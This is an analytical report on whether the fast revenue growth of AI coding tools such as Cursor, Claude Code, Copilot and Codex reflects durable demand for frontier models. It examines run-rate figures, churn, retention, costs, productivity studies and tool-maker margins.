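# Whether AI coding tools' revenue surge shows durable demand for frontier models

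## How fast has coding revenue grown, and what do the figures measure?

AI coding tools use a language model to write, change and test software. The best known are Microsoft's GitHub Copilot, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and Cursor, which is made by a San Francisco start-up. Between 2024 and 2026, these and similar tools became some of the fastest-growing sources of revenue in software. Many investors read that growth as evidence of lasting demand for frontier models, the most capable AI models available at a given time, which usually sell at the highest prices. The companies that train them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are called labs.

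### From finishing a line to finishing a task

Copilot, which GitHub released to the public in 2022, began as a kind of autocomplete that suggested the next line or two as the programmer typed. Chat panels came next, where a programmer could ask about a piece of code and paste in the answer. Since 2025 the growth has been in coding agents. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a private research firm's profile of the company, a developer gives Claude Code a task, such as fixing a bug, and the program reads the codebase, edits files, runs commands and tests, and returns the changes for review. Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI followed with a command-line version of Codex in April and a cloud version in May.

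An agent sends far more text through the model than a chat does. The model keeps no memory between calls, so at every step the agent has to resend everything so far, including the instructions, files, test results and earlier edits. Labs charge for all of that text by the token, which is about three-quarters of an English word.

Revenue can climb steeply while the number of users barely changes, because a coding agent can use far more tokens than a chat. At the prices Sacra lists for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model ($4 per million tokens in, $20 per million out), a hypothetical chat with a 500-token question and a 500-token answer would cost a little over one cent. If an agent instead fixed a bug in 40 steps, sending an average of 55,000 tokens and getting 500 back each time, it would use 2.2 million tokens in and 20,000 out. That would cost $9.20, more than 700 times the price of the chat. Anthropic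 discounts text that a program sends repeatedly, so the real bill would be lower, but still far more than a cent.

Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports that people on Anthropic's plan for large companies who do not use it for coding cost their employers less than $75 a month on average. According to 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, a Chinese reading of the same filing, the top 5% of Claude Code users on that plan spend about 20 times as much, or roughly $1,500 a month. Comparing average non-coding users with the heaviest Claude Code users exaggerates the difference between coding and other uses, since the typical Claude Code user presumably spends an amount well between the two.

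### Who pays whom

A developer often starts on a personal plan at about $20 a month, and the employer takes over the bill once the tool becomes popular. If the tool is Cursor, the employer pays a tool maker, a company that sells a coding product built wholly or partly on models bought from labs. The tool maker accesses a lab's models through its API, the interface that lets one company's software call another company's model, and pays the lab by the token.

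Labs also sell coding agents directly. An employer that buys Claude Code pays Anthropic, which therefore competes with the tool makers that buy its models. An employer can also buy Claude through its existing account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and the cloud company takes a cut. Labs spend part of what they receive on computing, often from the same cloud companies.

So a strong sale at the employer's end does not guarantee a strong sale at the lab's end. A tool maker can keep every customer it has and still send less money to the lab, by switching some of the work to a cheaper model. "Durable demand" can therefore mean at least three things:

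1. Customers will go on paying for AI coding.
2. Customers will go on paying for frontier models in particular, and not settle for something older or cheaper.
3. The spending will spread from coding to other kinds of work.

People often conflate lasting demand for coding tools with lasting demand for frontier models, in coding or in other professions. Programmers might keep using agents but find that last year's model, at a tenth of the price, is good enough, which would be good for tool makers and bad for labs. Or programmers might keep insisting on the best model while lawyers and accountants see little need for it. Labs would then have a good business in one profession, but not the general business that their spending on data centres presupposes. Fast growth in coding revenue is most directly evidence of demand in coding, and even there it mostly shows current demand.

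### The reported figures

None of the product figures below are audited. The most reliable are those that companies publish when they raise money. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, argued that Anthropic's numbers are credible because they appeared in its funding announcements, and lying to investors who had just put in $65 billion would be securities fraud. The same argument applies to the latest figure for Claude Code, which Anthropic published in February 2026 when it announced a $30 billion round. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* reports that Claude Code reached its first billion within six months of launch.

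Cursor's early revenue milestones come from its own funding announcements and from the press. The later figures are less certain. Press reports put revenue at $4 billion in June 2026, by which time SpaceX had secured the right to buy the company. 鲍's *AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, a history of the company from around the same time, gives $2.7 billion, about 14 times the level of a year earlier. That implies earlier revenue of roughly $190 million, which Cursor had well exceeded by June 2025. The $2.7 billion figure therefore probably describes the spring of 2026, which would make it consistent with the $4 billion reported for June.

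There seems to be no current public revenue figure for Copilot or Codex. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that chief executive Satya Nadella said on Microsoft's October 2026 earnings call that customers' use of credits, the units in which GitHub bills for usage, had more than doubled for GitHub's agent features. For OpenAI, the only figure is the company-wide total in EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Cognition, a smaller firm that makes an agent called Devin, released new figures with its latest funding round, according to EconoTimes' *Cognition's Latest Financing Sets Valuation at $78 Billion* (2026).

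| Product | Date | Annualised revenue | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | January 2025 | about $100 million | press reports |
| Cursor | June 2025 | $500 million | company-stated |
| Cursor | November 2025 | $1 billion | company-stated |
| Cursor | February 2026 | about $2 billion | implied by 鲍's comparison with Claude Code |
| Cursor | June 2026 | $4 billion | press reports; 鲍 has $2.7 billion, probably for the spring |
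| Claude Code | May 2025 | general release | company-stated |
| Claude Code | November 2025 | about $1 billion | company-stated, via Futurum Group |
| Claude Code | February 2026 | over $2.5 billion | company-stated, Anthropic |
| GitHub Copilot | October 2026 | growth only: agent credit use more than doubled | company-stated, via Millward |
| Codex | November 2026 | none; OpenAI as a whole about $50 billion | press report, EconoTimes |
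| Cognition | September 2026 | nearly $900 million | company-stated, via EconoTimes |
| Cognition | December 2026 | above $1.4 billion | company-stated, via EconoTimes |

On these numbers, Cursor's revenue grew fortyfold in 17 months, or 27-fold even if the $2.7 billion figure belongs to June. Cognition's grew by more than half in about three months. OpenAI's total revenue had been flat for two months, and its quarter was running nearly 20% below internal projections. But its coding revenue could easily have grown while other revenue shrank, so the flat total is very weak evidence about Codex.

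The table also lacks the most useful figure it could have, Claude Code's current revenue. The last available figure is ten months old, and Anthropic's total revenue has multiplied since then.

### Run rate and recognised revenue

Nearly every figure in the table is run-rate revenue, which is revenue from a recent short period, often a month, scaled up to a year. Recognised revenue is what a company books under accounting rules for a period that has ended. Anthropic is a good company for comparing the two because it had to publish accounts before selling shares to the public. That sale closed on 20 November at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026).

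Anthropic's interim accounts show revenue of $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. These accounts are unaudited, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Nolan (2026) calculates in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that quarter-on-quarter growth fell from about 144% to about 47%.

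Anthropic's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is about $68 billion. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the company's next prospectus amendment gave a run rate of about $81 billion for 31 October. The $13 billion gap is mostly due to how the two figures are calculated.

If a company bills $100 in July, $120 in August and $144 in September, its quarterly total is $364, or $1,456 annualised. Its run rate, which is September's total times twelve, is $1,728, or 19% more. If it bills $173 in October, the run rate rises to about $2,070, 42% above the annualised quarter. Both measures are accurate, but the quarterly one includes months when the company was smaller, while the run rate uses only the latest month. Faster growth widens the gap, and a company with flat sales would have none.

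Ehsan calculates that Anthropic's run rate was about $71 billion on 30 September. So only about $3 billion of the gap had opened by the end of the quarter, and the other $10 billion opened in October. Growth of 47% a quarter is nearly 14% a month. If sales had grown steadily at that rate, the October run rate would have been about $87 billion, higher than the one Anthropic reported.

A better way to test whether the run rates were honest is to compare them with the later accounts. Willison collected the run rates Anthropic announced: about $9 billion at the end of 2025, $14 billion in February, over $30 billion in early April and $47 billion in May. Sacra estimates $65 billion for July.

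| Quarter of 2026 | Recognised revenue | Times four | Run rate near the start | Run rate near the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $18.9 billion | $9 billion | $30 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $46.2 billion | $30 billion | $65 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $67.8 billion | $65 billion | $71 billion |

Each time, the annualised quarter is close to the midpoint of the run rates on either side of it, which is about where it should be if the run rates were accurate. This check is rough because the July figure is an outside estimate. Still, the accounts support April's $30 billion figure, which some commentators had refused to believe (Willison mentions the tech critic Ed Zitron).

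A run rate cannot show whether the last month was typical. According to Ehsan, Anthropic multiplies usage fees from the past 28 days by 13, then adds monthly subscription fees times 12. Usage fees made up 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026), and customers can cut usage overnight. They can also increase it by accident. Willison relays an anonymous story from Axios about a company that forgot to set spending limits and spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. If the story is true, that mistake would have added $6 billion to the run rate.

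Anthropic cautions in the filing that the number is not a forecast, that nobody outside the company has verified it, and that it can include revenue from customers later found to have broken its usage rules. Anthropic estimates, according to Sacra, that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5–7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. On revenue of $33.2 billion, that is around $2 billion.

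### The same dollar, twice

The total of the revenue table overstates the size of the AI coding market because it counts some spending twice. If an employer pays Cursor $100 and Cursor pays Anthropic $70 of that for model use (an invented split), Cursor correctly reports $100 of revenue and Anthropic correctly reports $70. The sum is $170, but customers spent only $100.

The overlap may once have been very large. 鲍 cites an employee familiar with the numbers as saying that Cursor, in its early days, accounted for some 40–50% of Anthropic's revenue. This is hard to reconcile with the accounts. Anthropic took in $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025, or about $580 million a quarter. Cursor, at its June 2025 pace of $500 million a year, was collecting about $125 million a quarter. Even if it had paid all of that to Anthropic, it would have supplied only about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue.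 To reach 40%, it would have had to pay Anthropic about twice what it took in. Cursor did sell at a loss in this period, so it could have paid somewhat more than it collected, but the claim sounds more like one extreme month, or an exaggeration, than Cursor's typical share.

By 2026, Anthropic depended less on its largest customers. Sacra reports that no customer accounted for more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of that year, and that the top five together accounted for about a quarter.

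Sales through cloud companies raise a separate problem, because the same sale can be recorded as two different revenue figures. Suppose a customer buys $100 of Claude through Amazon and Amazon keeps $20 (again an invented split). Anthropic can book this gross, as $100 of revenue and $20 of cost, or net, as $80 of revenue. It keeps $80 either way. Futurum Group reports that Anthropic books these sales gross and counts the cloud companies' share as a sales and marketing expense. According to 华尔街见闻, the share of Anthropic's revenue that came through the clouds rose from about 11% in 2023 to about 48% in the first half of 2026.

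Franzen puts Anthropic's spending on sales, marketing and partnerships at $3.17 billion in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.3 billion. Even if all of that spending had gone to cloud partners, booking revenue net instead of gross would have lowered the total by a little under a fifth. The true effect must be smaller, because the $3.17 billion also covers advertising and other marketing. The difference does not change the overall picture of growth, but it matters when ranking Anthropic against a lab that books net.

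### How much of a lab's revenue is coding?

In February 2026 Claude Code's run-rate revenue was over $2.5 billion, about 18% of Anthropic's $14 billion total. Anthropic said the product's run rate had more than doubled since the start of the year, so its share must have risen from less than 14%, or under about $1.25 billion of a $9 billion total. Over those six weeks Claude Code supplied about a quarter of the company's new run-rate revenue, perhaps a little more.

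Coding's share of Anthropic's revenue was surely higher than 18%, because that figure leaves out API sales to Cursor, other tool makers, and companies that built their own coding agents on Claude. If Cursor, whose revenue was then about $2 billion, was paying half of it to Anthropic, that alone would add seven points and bring the share to 25%. Half is a guess, but a plausible one, because model use was Cursor's main cost. Other API customers' spending on coding pushes the share up further, by an amount nobody outside Anthropic can know.

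Not all Claude Code revenue comes from coding, because people also use it for documents and data analysis. A $20 subscription also covers both ordinary chat and Claude Code, and Anthropic did not explain in its announcement how it divided that revenue between the two.

Anthropic's prospectus does not show what percentage of revenue comes from coding. According to 华尔街见闻, the revenue note in the accounts splits sales by how customers pay, not by product. Sacra puts usage fees at $26.3 billion and subscriptions at $6.9 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Claude Code brings in both kinds of revenue, so the split doesn't measure coding's share. Anthropic also gives the share of sales made through cloud providers, the number of large customers, and a comparison of spending by users with and without Claude Code. All of these figures are consistent with coding being the heaviest use.

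An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, before the prospectus was public, called Claude Code the biggest catalyst of the company's growth, citing the February figure. He may well be right. If Claude Code had kept its 18% share of the company's revenue, it would have been running at more than $14 billion a year by the end of October, several times Cursor's highest reported figure. But this extrapolates from a single data point, from when the company was about a sixth of its later size. OpenAI's $50 billion total comes with no figure for Codex, so Codex could account for almost any share of it.

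## Do customers stay, and does the spending pay off?

Churn is the loss of customers or of their spending over a period. It includes both developers who drop Cursor for Claude Code and developers who give up coding agents altogether, but only the second group reduces demand for AI coding. Switching moves revenue from one seller to another, which hurts Cursor but is weak evidence of whether programmers will keep paying.

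### Changing tools and giving them up

Switching between tools has been common. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company with several hundred engineers for 28 months. Its developers started on Cursor and took up Claude Code in mid-2025, and the company had dropped Cursor by February 2026. But the company ended up spending much more on AI coding tools. Its spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

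GitHub Copilot lost ground in a similar way. According to venture investor Tunguz (2026), its daily installs peaked and began to fall within six months of the arrival of Claude Code and Codex. But installs count only new users, so they can fall while existing customers spend more. Microsoft's October figures for Copilot's agent features suggest this happened.

Customers of Brex, which issues corporate cards, spent more on Cursor every month in 2025, and Fortune (2025) reports that this was true of no other vendor in Brex's data. In early 2026, individual developers reportedly started to leave Cursor, while companies' share of its revenue rose from about 60% to about 75%. Individuals' share therefore fell from about 40% to about 25%, but their total spending fell only if Cursor's revenue grew by less than about 60% over the same period. That revenue roughly doubled between November 2025 and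 February 2026, so individuals as a group may well have been spending more than before.

Developers drop models even faster than they drop tools. The venture capital firm a16z found that almost 35% of people who started using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 were still active five months later, a share it considers remarkably high.

It is harder to find out how many customers stop paying for AI altogether. The best public evidence comes from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment to more than 85,000 US businesses and publishes data on their AI spending. Start-ups and technology firms are overrepresented among its customers, and most of its figures cover all AI spending, not only coding. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*, which covers January 2026, puts monthly churn at about 4% of businesses for both OpenAI and Anthropic. If that rate held for a year, about 39% of customers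 would leave, which is a lot for business software.

But a business that cancels one lab often still pays the other. In January, 79% of Anthropic's customers on Ramp also paid OpenAI. Ramp concluded that businesses were adding a second supplier rather than switching, partly because the two labs had the same churn rate. Equal churn is weak evidence for this, since customers leaving each lab for the other would also produce it. In February, OpenAI's share of businesses fell 1.5 points, which Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* calls the largest one-month drop it had recorded for any AI model company. In April it fell another 2.9 points while Anthropic's rose 3.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). So some businesses probably did switch in the spring.

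Kharazian (2026), Ramp's lead economist, reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that OpenAI had recovered to 40.6% of businesses by October, from 32.3% in April, while Anthropic had 44.8%. The share of businesses paying for any AI was 56.8%, up from 46.8% in January. The two labs' shares add up to 85.4%, so at least 28.6% of businesses must have been paying both, compared with 16% in January. Okta, a company that manages employee logins, concludes from its own data that businesses have probably made up their minds about AI's value, but not about which platform they prefer.

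On this evidence, more businesses are starting to pay for AI than are stopping, and many keep two suppliers. A company with two suppliers can move all its coding from one to the other in an afternoon without cancelling anything, so a count of cancellations will miss a lot of switching.

### What a retention rate of 900% means

Software investors usually judge customer loyalty by net revenue retention, which is what last year's customers pay now divided by what they paid then. A good software company might report 120%. Anthropic's figure is about 900%, according to Sacra.

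Net revenue retention can be high even when most customers leave. Suppose ten customers pay $1 each. Over the next year, nine of them leave and the tenth increases its spending to $90. Net revenue retention is $90 divided by the original $10, or 900%. Gross revenue retention, which ignores increases in spending, is 10%.

Anthropic's growth clearly didn't come from a single surviving customer, since more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, for a combined $26.1 billion. But it's quite possible that Anthropic lost many customers while those who stayed spent much more. If it lost customers at Ramp's 4% a month for a year, and those who left were of average size, the remaining 61% would need to have increased their spending almost fifteenfold to produce 900%. The customers who leave are probably small, though, so their departure would barely affect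 the figure.

Net revenue retention is also slow to show a cutback. A customer that paid $1 in September 2025, $10 in July 2026 and $9 in September 2026 would have 900% retention, even though it had just cut its bill by a tenth.

The retention figure is more useful for showing where growth came from. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about 12 times that of a year earlier. If the retention figure compares similar periods, existing customers account for nine of those twelve, or roughly three-quarters of current revenue, and customers who joined within the year account for the rest. So most of the growth came from customers who had already tried the product and decided to buy far more of it, which is decent evidence that they found it useful, at least up to the autumn of 2026.

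### How much revenue is under contract

Most of these customers have not promised to keep buying. About 79% of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage fees, which can stop suddenly, and many subscribers pay by the month.

Sacra reports that Anthropic had $13.8 billion in contracted revenue not yet recognised on 30 September. That is about 2.4 months of sales at the third-quarter pace of about $5.7 billion a month. The equivalent figure at the end of June was $10.8 billion, or 2.8 months at the second-quarter pace, so contracted revenue grew more slowly than sales.

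Anthropic's own obligations are much firmer. It owes $69.8 billion for computing under purchase commitments and leases in the 12 months after September, about five times its contracted revenue. It can draw on its large cash reserves for a while, but it can only pay for that computing out of revenue if customers keep choosing its models.

An analyst quoted by Morningstar described the revenue as "repeatable but not necessarily contractual", which seems about right. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* advises buyers to resist long-term contracts so they don't get locked in to one vendor. While prices are falling and the best model changes every few months, a short contract makes sense even for a company certain it will still be buying AI in five years. The lack of contracts makes it easy for customers to leave, but it doesn't show that they want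 to.

### The backlash over cost

In 2026 some companies were unhappy with their AI bills. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* called this the "sticker shock" phase. An early Anthropic investor told Axios that companies were realizing how much they spent on Claude, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called concern about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far." Axios also cited a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consulting firm Bain, in which 40% reported cost savings from AI of less than 10%. The survey covered AI in general, though, and up to 60% of the companies may have saved 10% or more.

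Forrester says that some organisations have already pulled back because of usage costs. Microsoft reportedly cancelled licences that let its own employees use Claude Code, but it may have done so to save money, to move its engineers to its competing product, Copilot, or both.

Some other companies kept their tools but made cheaper models the default for all staff, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. The letter, from September, also reported that spending per employee among the top 1% of spenders had dropped 9.7% in August. These firms account for about 80% of what Ramp's customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic. Kharazian told Fortune (2026) that the decline was a "crack in the AI thesis".

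Spending had recovered from its August drop by October, when the same group's median reached about $10,200 per employee per month. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) gives Ramp's revised July peak as $9,873. The August drop is itself uncertain, because Ramp first put the July figure at about $7,400 and then at about $8,000. Those revisions are larger than the drop, so a single month's change is weak evidence.

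Anthropic's total revenue run rate also rose by more than 70% from May, shortly before the Axios article, to the end of October. If there was a revolt over cost, it was either small or outweighed by growth from other customers.

Ramp's October data are less encouraging. Total AI spending on the platform rose only 1.65% that month, and spending on Anthropic's tokens rose 0.5%, while Anthropic's run rate rose about 14%. These figures are hard to reconcile, but they measure different things. Ramp's data cover only its US customers, and when one of them buys Claude through a cloud company, the payment may not show up as Anthropic revenue. Anthropic's growth in October may have come mostly from other customers, such as large corporations and foreign firms. The run rate may also reflect an unusually busy 28 days.

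Spending by engineering departments is the figure most closely tied to coding. Kharazian reports that in October it was still below its summer high, although engineers were using the tools more. Their extra use was therefore not producing extra revenue.

### Why growth slowed in the third quarter

Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew by $6.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and by $5.4 billion in the third. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (2026) notes that this was the first time on record that the increase was smaller than the previous quarter's. Commentators have blamed lower prices, better rivals, summer holidays and tighter budgets. Of these, only tighter budgets would count directly against demand for AI coding.

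Nolan quotes Anthropic's estimate that price reductions and contractual discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the two quarters, roughly two-fifths of the shortfall of about $1.4 billion. Without these reductions and discounts, growth would have been about 52% instead of 47%, assuming that customers would have used just as much at the old prices, though they might have used less.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts more weight on the models. He writes that people disliked several of Anthropic's Opus releases and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also cites data-retention problems with Fable, Anthropic's most expensive line of models. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* found that businesses were adopting Fable more slowly than expected. A weak release can hurt revenue quickly, because more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six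 months old. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*, takes this as a sign that new models drive growth.

The adoption data only partly support Mowshowitz's account. The September figures fit it, with OpenAI gaining 1.12 points among Ramp's business customers and Anthropic gaining 0.25. But in August Anthropic gained more than OpenAI.

SaaStr tested the holiday explanation by comparing Anthropic's shortfall with the usual Christmas dip. AI spending falls by about 20% for two weeks around Christmas, which costs around 3% of a quarter's revenue. Anthropic's whole shortfall was about 8% of the quarter, so holidays alone would explain it only if the summer dip were about two and a half times as large as the Christmas one. SaaStr concludes that prices matter more. That seems too quick, because both causes can contribute. Setting aside the $600 million leaves a gap of about 5% of the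 quarter, or 1.6 times the Christmas dip. A summer dip of that size is possible because summer holidays last longer than two weeks, though there is little data on AI spending in August.

Tighter budgets are the hardest cause to measure. Ramp has heard from companies that steer staff to cheaper models, but it does not say how much they saved. The timing suggests a modest effect. Anthropic's run rate grew by about 9% in August and September together and then by 14% in October alone. Growth could be expected to rebound quickly once holidays end or new models come out, but companies that have just cut a budget don't usually restore it a month later. Mowshowitz had predicted that growth would pick up in the fourth quarter, and so far he looks right, though only one month of data is available.

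### Does the work pay for the tools?

Customers may keep paying for a while because they are enthusiastic or because management has told everyone to use AI, but they are more likely to keep paying for years if the tools are worth what they cost.

The company that He and colleagues studied is a useful case because it did nearly everything an AI enthusiast would recommend. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues review before it is merged. The company also set no limit on AI spending. The researchers had records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

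Output per active developer rose 109%, from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month. Part of that increase came from company-wide factors, so the researchers' more cautious estimate of AI's contribution is a 46% increase. Two other statistical methods gave increases of only about 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from zero, although the researchers think those methods understate a gain that builds up over time. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the true effect is uncertain.

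The developers don't seem to have gamed the target. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, the added work leaned towards features and bug fixes, and the share of changes later reverted did not rise. But the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and much of the remaining human review was approval without comment. Developers only revert changes when somebody notices a problem, so with less review, the revert rate could miss more problems.

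AI spending per pull request rose more than tenfold, but from a very low starting point relative to the cost of developers. Suppose a developer costs the company $15,000 a month. A bill of $856 is about 6% of that, so the tool pays for itself if it makes the developer 6% more useful. If AI does produce 46% more pull requests, the extra ones need to be worth only about an eighth as much as ordinary ones for the company to break even, before counting the cost of reviewing them. This helps explain why a sensible manager might approve the bill without being sure of the benefit.

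The setting was also unusually favourable, and the researchers treat their result as closer to an upper bound than an average. Most of the world's important software is old, and in the company's older code repositories AI raised output by a statistically insignificant 12%, compared with 44% in those created since 2022.

Results elsewhere are mixed. He et al. list experiments in which developers finished isolated tasks 21–56% faster with AI, and a field study in which experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with it. The field study used tools from early 2025, before coding agents worked well, so it is weak evidence about the products companies were buying in late 2026.

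A bigger worry is that faster coding may not lead to more useful software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose research MIT Sloan described in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

Faster coding may not raise a firm's revenue. People still have to decide what to build, review it, test it and sell it, and AI may not have sped up those jobs as much. At the company He and colleagues describe, the number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half. Even if a firm does ship more, its revenue may not change. If it charges 1,000 clients $100 a month and ships twenty features this year instead of ten, it still collects $100,000 a month unless the features attract new clients or justify a higher price. They may do neither if competitors have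 bought the same tools and shipped twenty features too. The clients would then get better software, but the firm would be paying Anthropic without earning more. The firm could employ fewer developers instead, which would show up in its accounts as lower payroll rather than higher revenue.

The standard reply is that gains from a new technology take time to appear. Companies' large investments in computers from the 1970s to the 1990s raised productivity only where the companies also reorganised their work and trained people. A study of developers found something similar on a smaller scale. Their output rose by about 12% when they first used AI, but in the month-by-month estimates it was about 1.5 times its old level after three months and nearly double after nine. The models were also improving over those months, and the researchers could not separate the effect of practice from that of better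 models.

The reply is plausible but rather convenient, since it could be made after any disappointing year. Companies also have to keep paying while they wait. The company in the study took ten months to reach its target, with no cap on spending and a chief technology officer who had publicly promised to reach it. A company that reviewed its AI budget every quarter might have given up after the first or second review.

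## Do coding tools need frontier models, and who earns the margin?

A company can lose money on a customer who is happy with its coding tool. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, and software companies routinely have gross margins of 70–80%, according to Dotan (2025), in *Cursor's Popularity Has Come at a Cost*. Serving one more user of ordinary software costs almost nothing, but the maker of a coding tool has to buy tokens from a lab for every task its users run.

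### Flat prices and metered costs

Suppose ten developers each pay $20 a month for a flat subscription. Nine of them use $10 worth of tokens each, and the tenth runs agents all day and uses $156 worth. The tool maker collects $200 and pays $246 for tokens, so its gross margin is minus 23%, the figure press reports gave for Cursor in January 2026. Ten more developers with the same habits would double both the revenue and the loss. Cursor was bringing in $2 billion a year by February. At a margin of minus 23%, it would lose $460 million a year before paying any staff.

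Raising the price to $25 would cover the cost only if all ten users stayed, and the nine light users have much more reason to leave than the tenth.

Dotan's sources described a similar pattern at Cursor in August 2025. The biggest losses came from some individual developers who ran up huge bills on subscriptions. Business customers were far more profitable because they paid partly per seat and partly for usage.

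Cursor had already tried to fix the problem that June. According to press summaries in Simplify's *Anysphere*, a profile of Cursor's parent company, Cursor replaced its request limits with an allowance of computing at API prices. For $20, users got about 225 requests to Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model, or roughly nine cents each. Some users ran out after a few prompts and got unexpected bills. The chief executive, Michael Truell, apologised and offered refunds.

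In the spring of 2026, the press reported that Cursor's gross margin had turned slightly positive, but Asplund's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* still put it at about minus 20% around the time of the sale. Accounting may explain part of the difference. The Information reports that some start-ups, including Cursor, book part of their model costs as marketing. If a company with $1.23 of direct costs for every dollar of revenue moved 25 cents of them to its marketing budget, its gross margin would rise from minus 23% to plus 2%, though its total costs would stay the same.

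### How much of the demand is subsidised?

People will buy a lot of something that costs $1.23 to supply and sells for $1. The tenth developer in the example would probably use far fewer tokens if he had to pay $156 for them. Olson (2026) argues in *Musk Chases the Smart AI Money in $60 Billion Deal* that growing as fast as possible, which made fortunes in social media and ride-hailing, works less well in AI.

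The usual answer is that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage fees. Anthropic's standard plan for large companies charges a seat fee plus usage at API rates, according to Sacra. These customers see the full price and keep buying.

This answer is incomplete because Cursor is a metered customer too. If Cursor's investors fund a discount for developers, Anthropic still receives full price. This effect was probably small in 2026. A margin of minus 20% on $4 billion of revenue is a subsidy of $800 million a year. Even if all of it had gone to Anthropic, it would have been little more than 1% of Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue. Other start-ups also buy tokens with investors' money, and nobody seems to have measured how much. Subsidy was a much bigger worry in 2025, when Anthropic relied heavily on two tool makers.

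### Suppliers become rivals

In August 2025, VentureBeat reported that Cursor and GitHub Copilot accounted for about $1.2 billion of Anthropic's revenue when its run rate reached $4 billion. PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Get 80% of Revenue From 1% of Customers* compares the same $1.2 billion with a later run rate of $5 billion. The two customers' share was therefore between 24% and 30%.

Cursor depended on Anthropic just as much, and Anthropic was by then selling Claude Code. According to 鲍, Anthropic executives had privately assured Cursor's managers that Claude Code was more of a research project than a major commercial effort. Within a year it was bringing in more revenue than Cursor. Anthropic had also cut off Windsurf, another coding start-up, while Windsurf was in talks to be acquired, so Cursor had reason to fear the same treatment.

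On 5 January 2026 Truell called an urgent staff meeting and said Cursor had to build its own models. Cursor had launched a coding model called Composer a few months earlier. It built later versions on Kimi, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI. Kimi's trained parameters are public, so anyone with the hardware can run the model or train it further. Cursor says it did more than 85% of the work behind Composer 2.5, released in May, but by starting from Kimi it avoided training a model from scratch.

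Cursor still lacked computing power, which SpaceX had plenty of after absorbing Elon Musk's lab xAI in February. In April, SpaceX agreed either to buy Cursor for $60 billion or to pay $10 billion for joint work. Granda (2026), in *SpaceX x Cursor*, called the deal an admission that xAI was well behind the leading labs, and warned that Cursor could lose its main advantage, which was that users could pick whichever lab's model worked best. On 14 August, the day the purchase closed, Musk told Cursor's staff that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*.

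Two weeks later OpenAI said it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would give it no new models in the meantime. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explained that Musk's businesses had broken contracts before and that OpenAI couldn't be confident they would respect this one. Cursor had been one of OpenAI's five largest customers at the start of 2026, and in the spring OpenAI expected it to bring in more than $1 billion a year, according to Wired reporting cited in 凤凰网's *与马斯克断交，OpenAI失去了一家10亿美元大客户* (2026). IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argued that the withdrawal would also benefit OpenAI commercially by strengthening Codex.

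OpenAI never cut Cursor off. It extended the deadline in November and announced a new agreement on 2 December, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026). SpaceX had just renamed Cursor "Grok Build", after its own Grok models, but the tool now offers OpenAI's whole GPT-6 family and still offers models from Anthropic and Google. Even a tool maker owned by a lab saw a reason to keep selling the best models from rival labs.

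### Cursor after the sale

Cursor brought in $608 million between 14 August and 30 September, according to *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* (Ehsan, 2026). Over 48 days, that is a pace of about $4.6 billion a year, up from the $4 billion reported for June. Revenue therefore kept growing after the sale, though much more slowly than in the winter, when it doubled in about three months. OpenAI's existing models were still available during this period, so the figure doesn't show how Cursor would have done without them.

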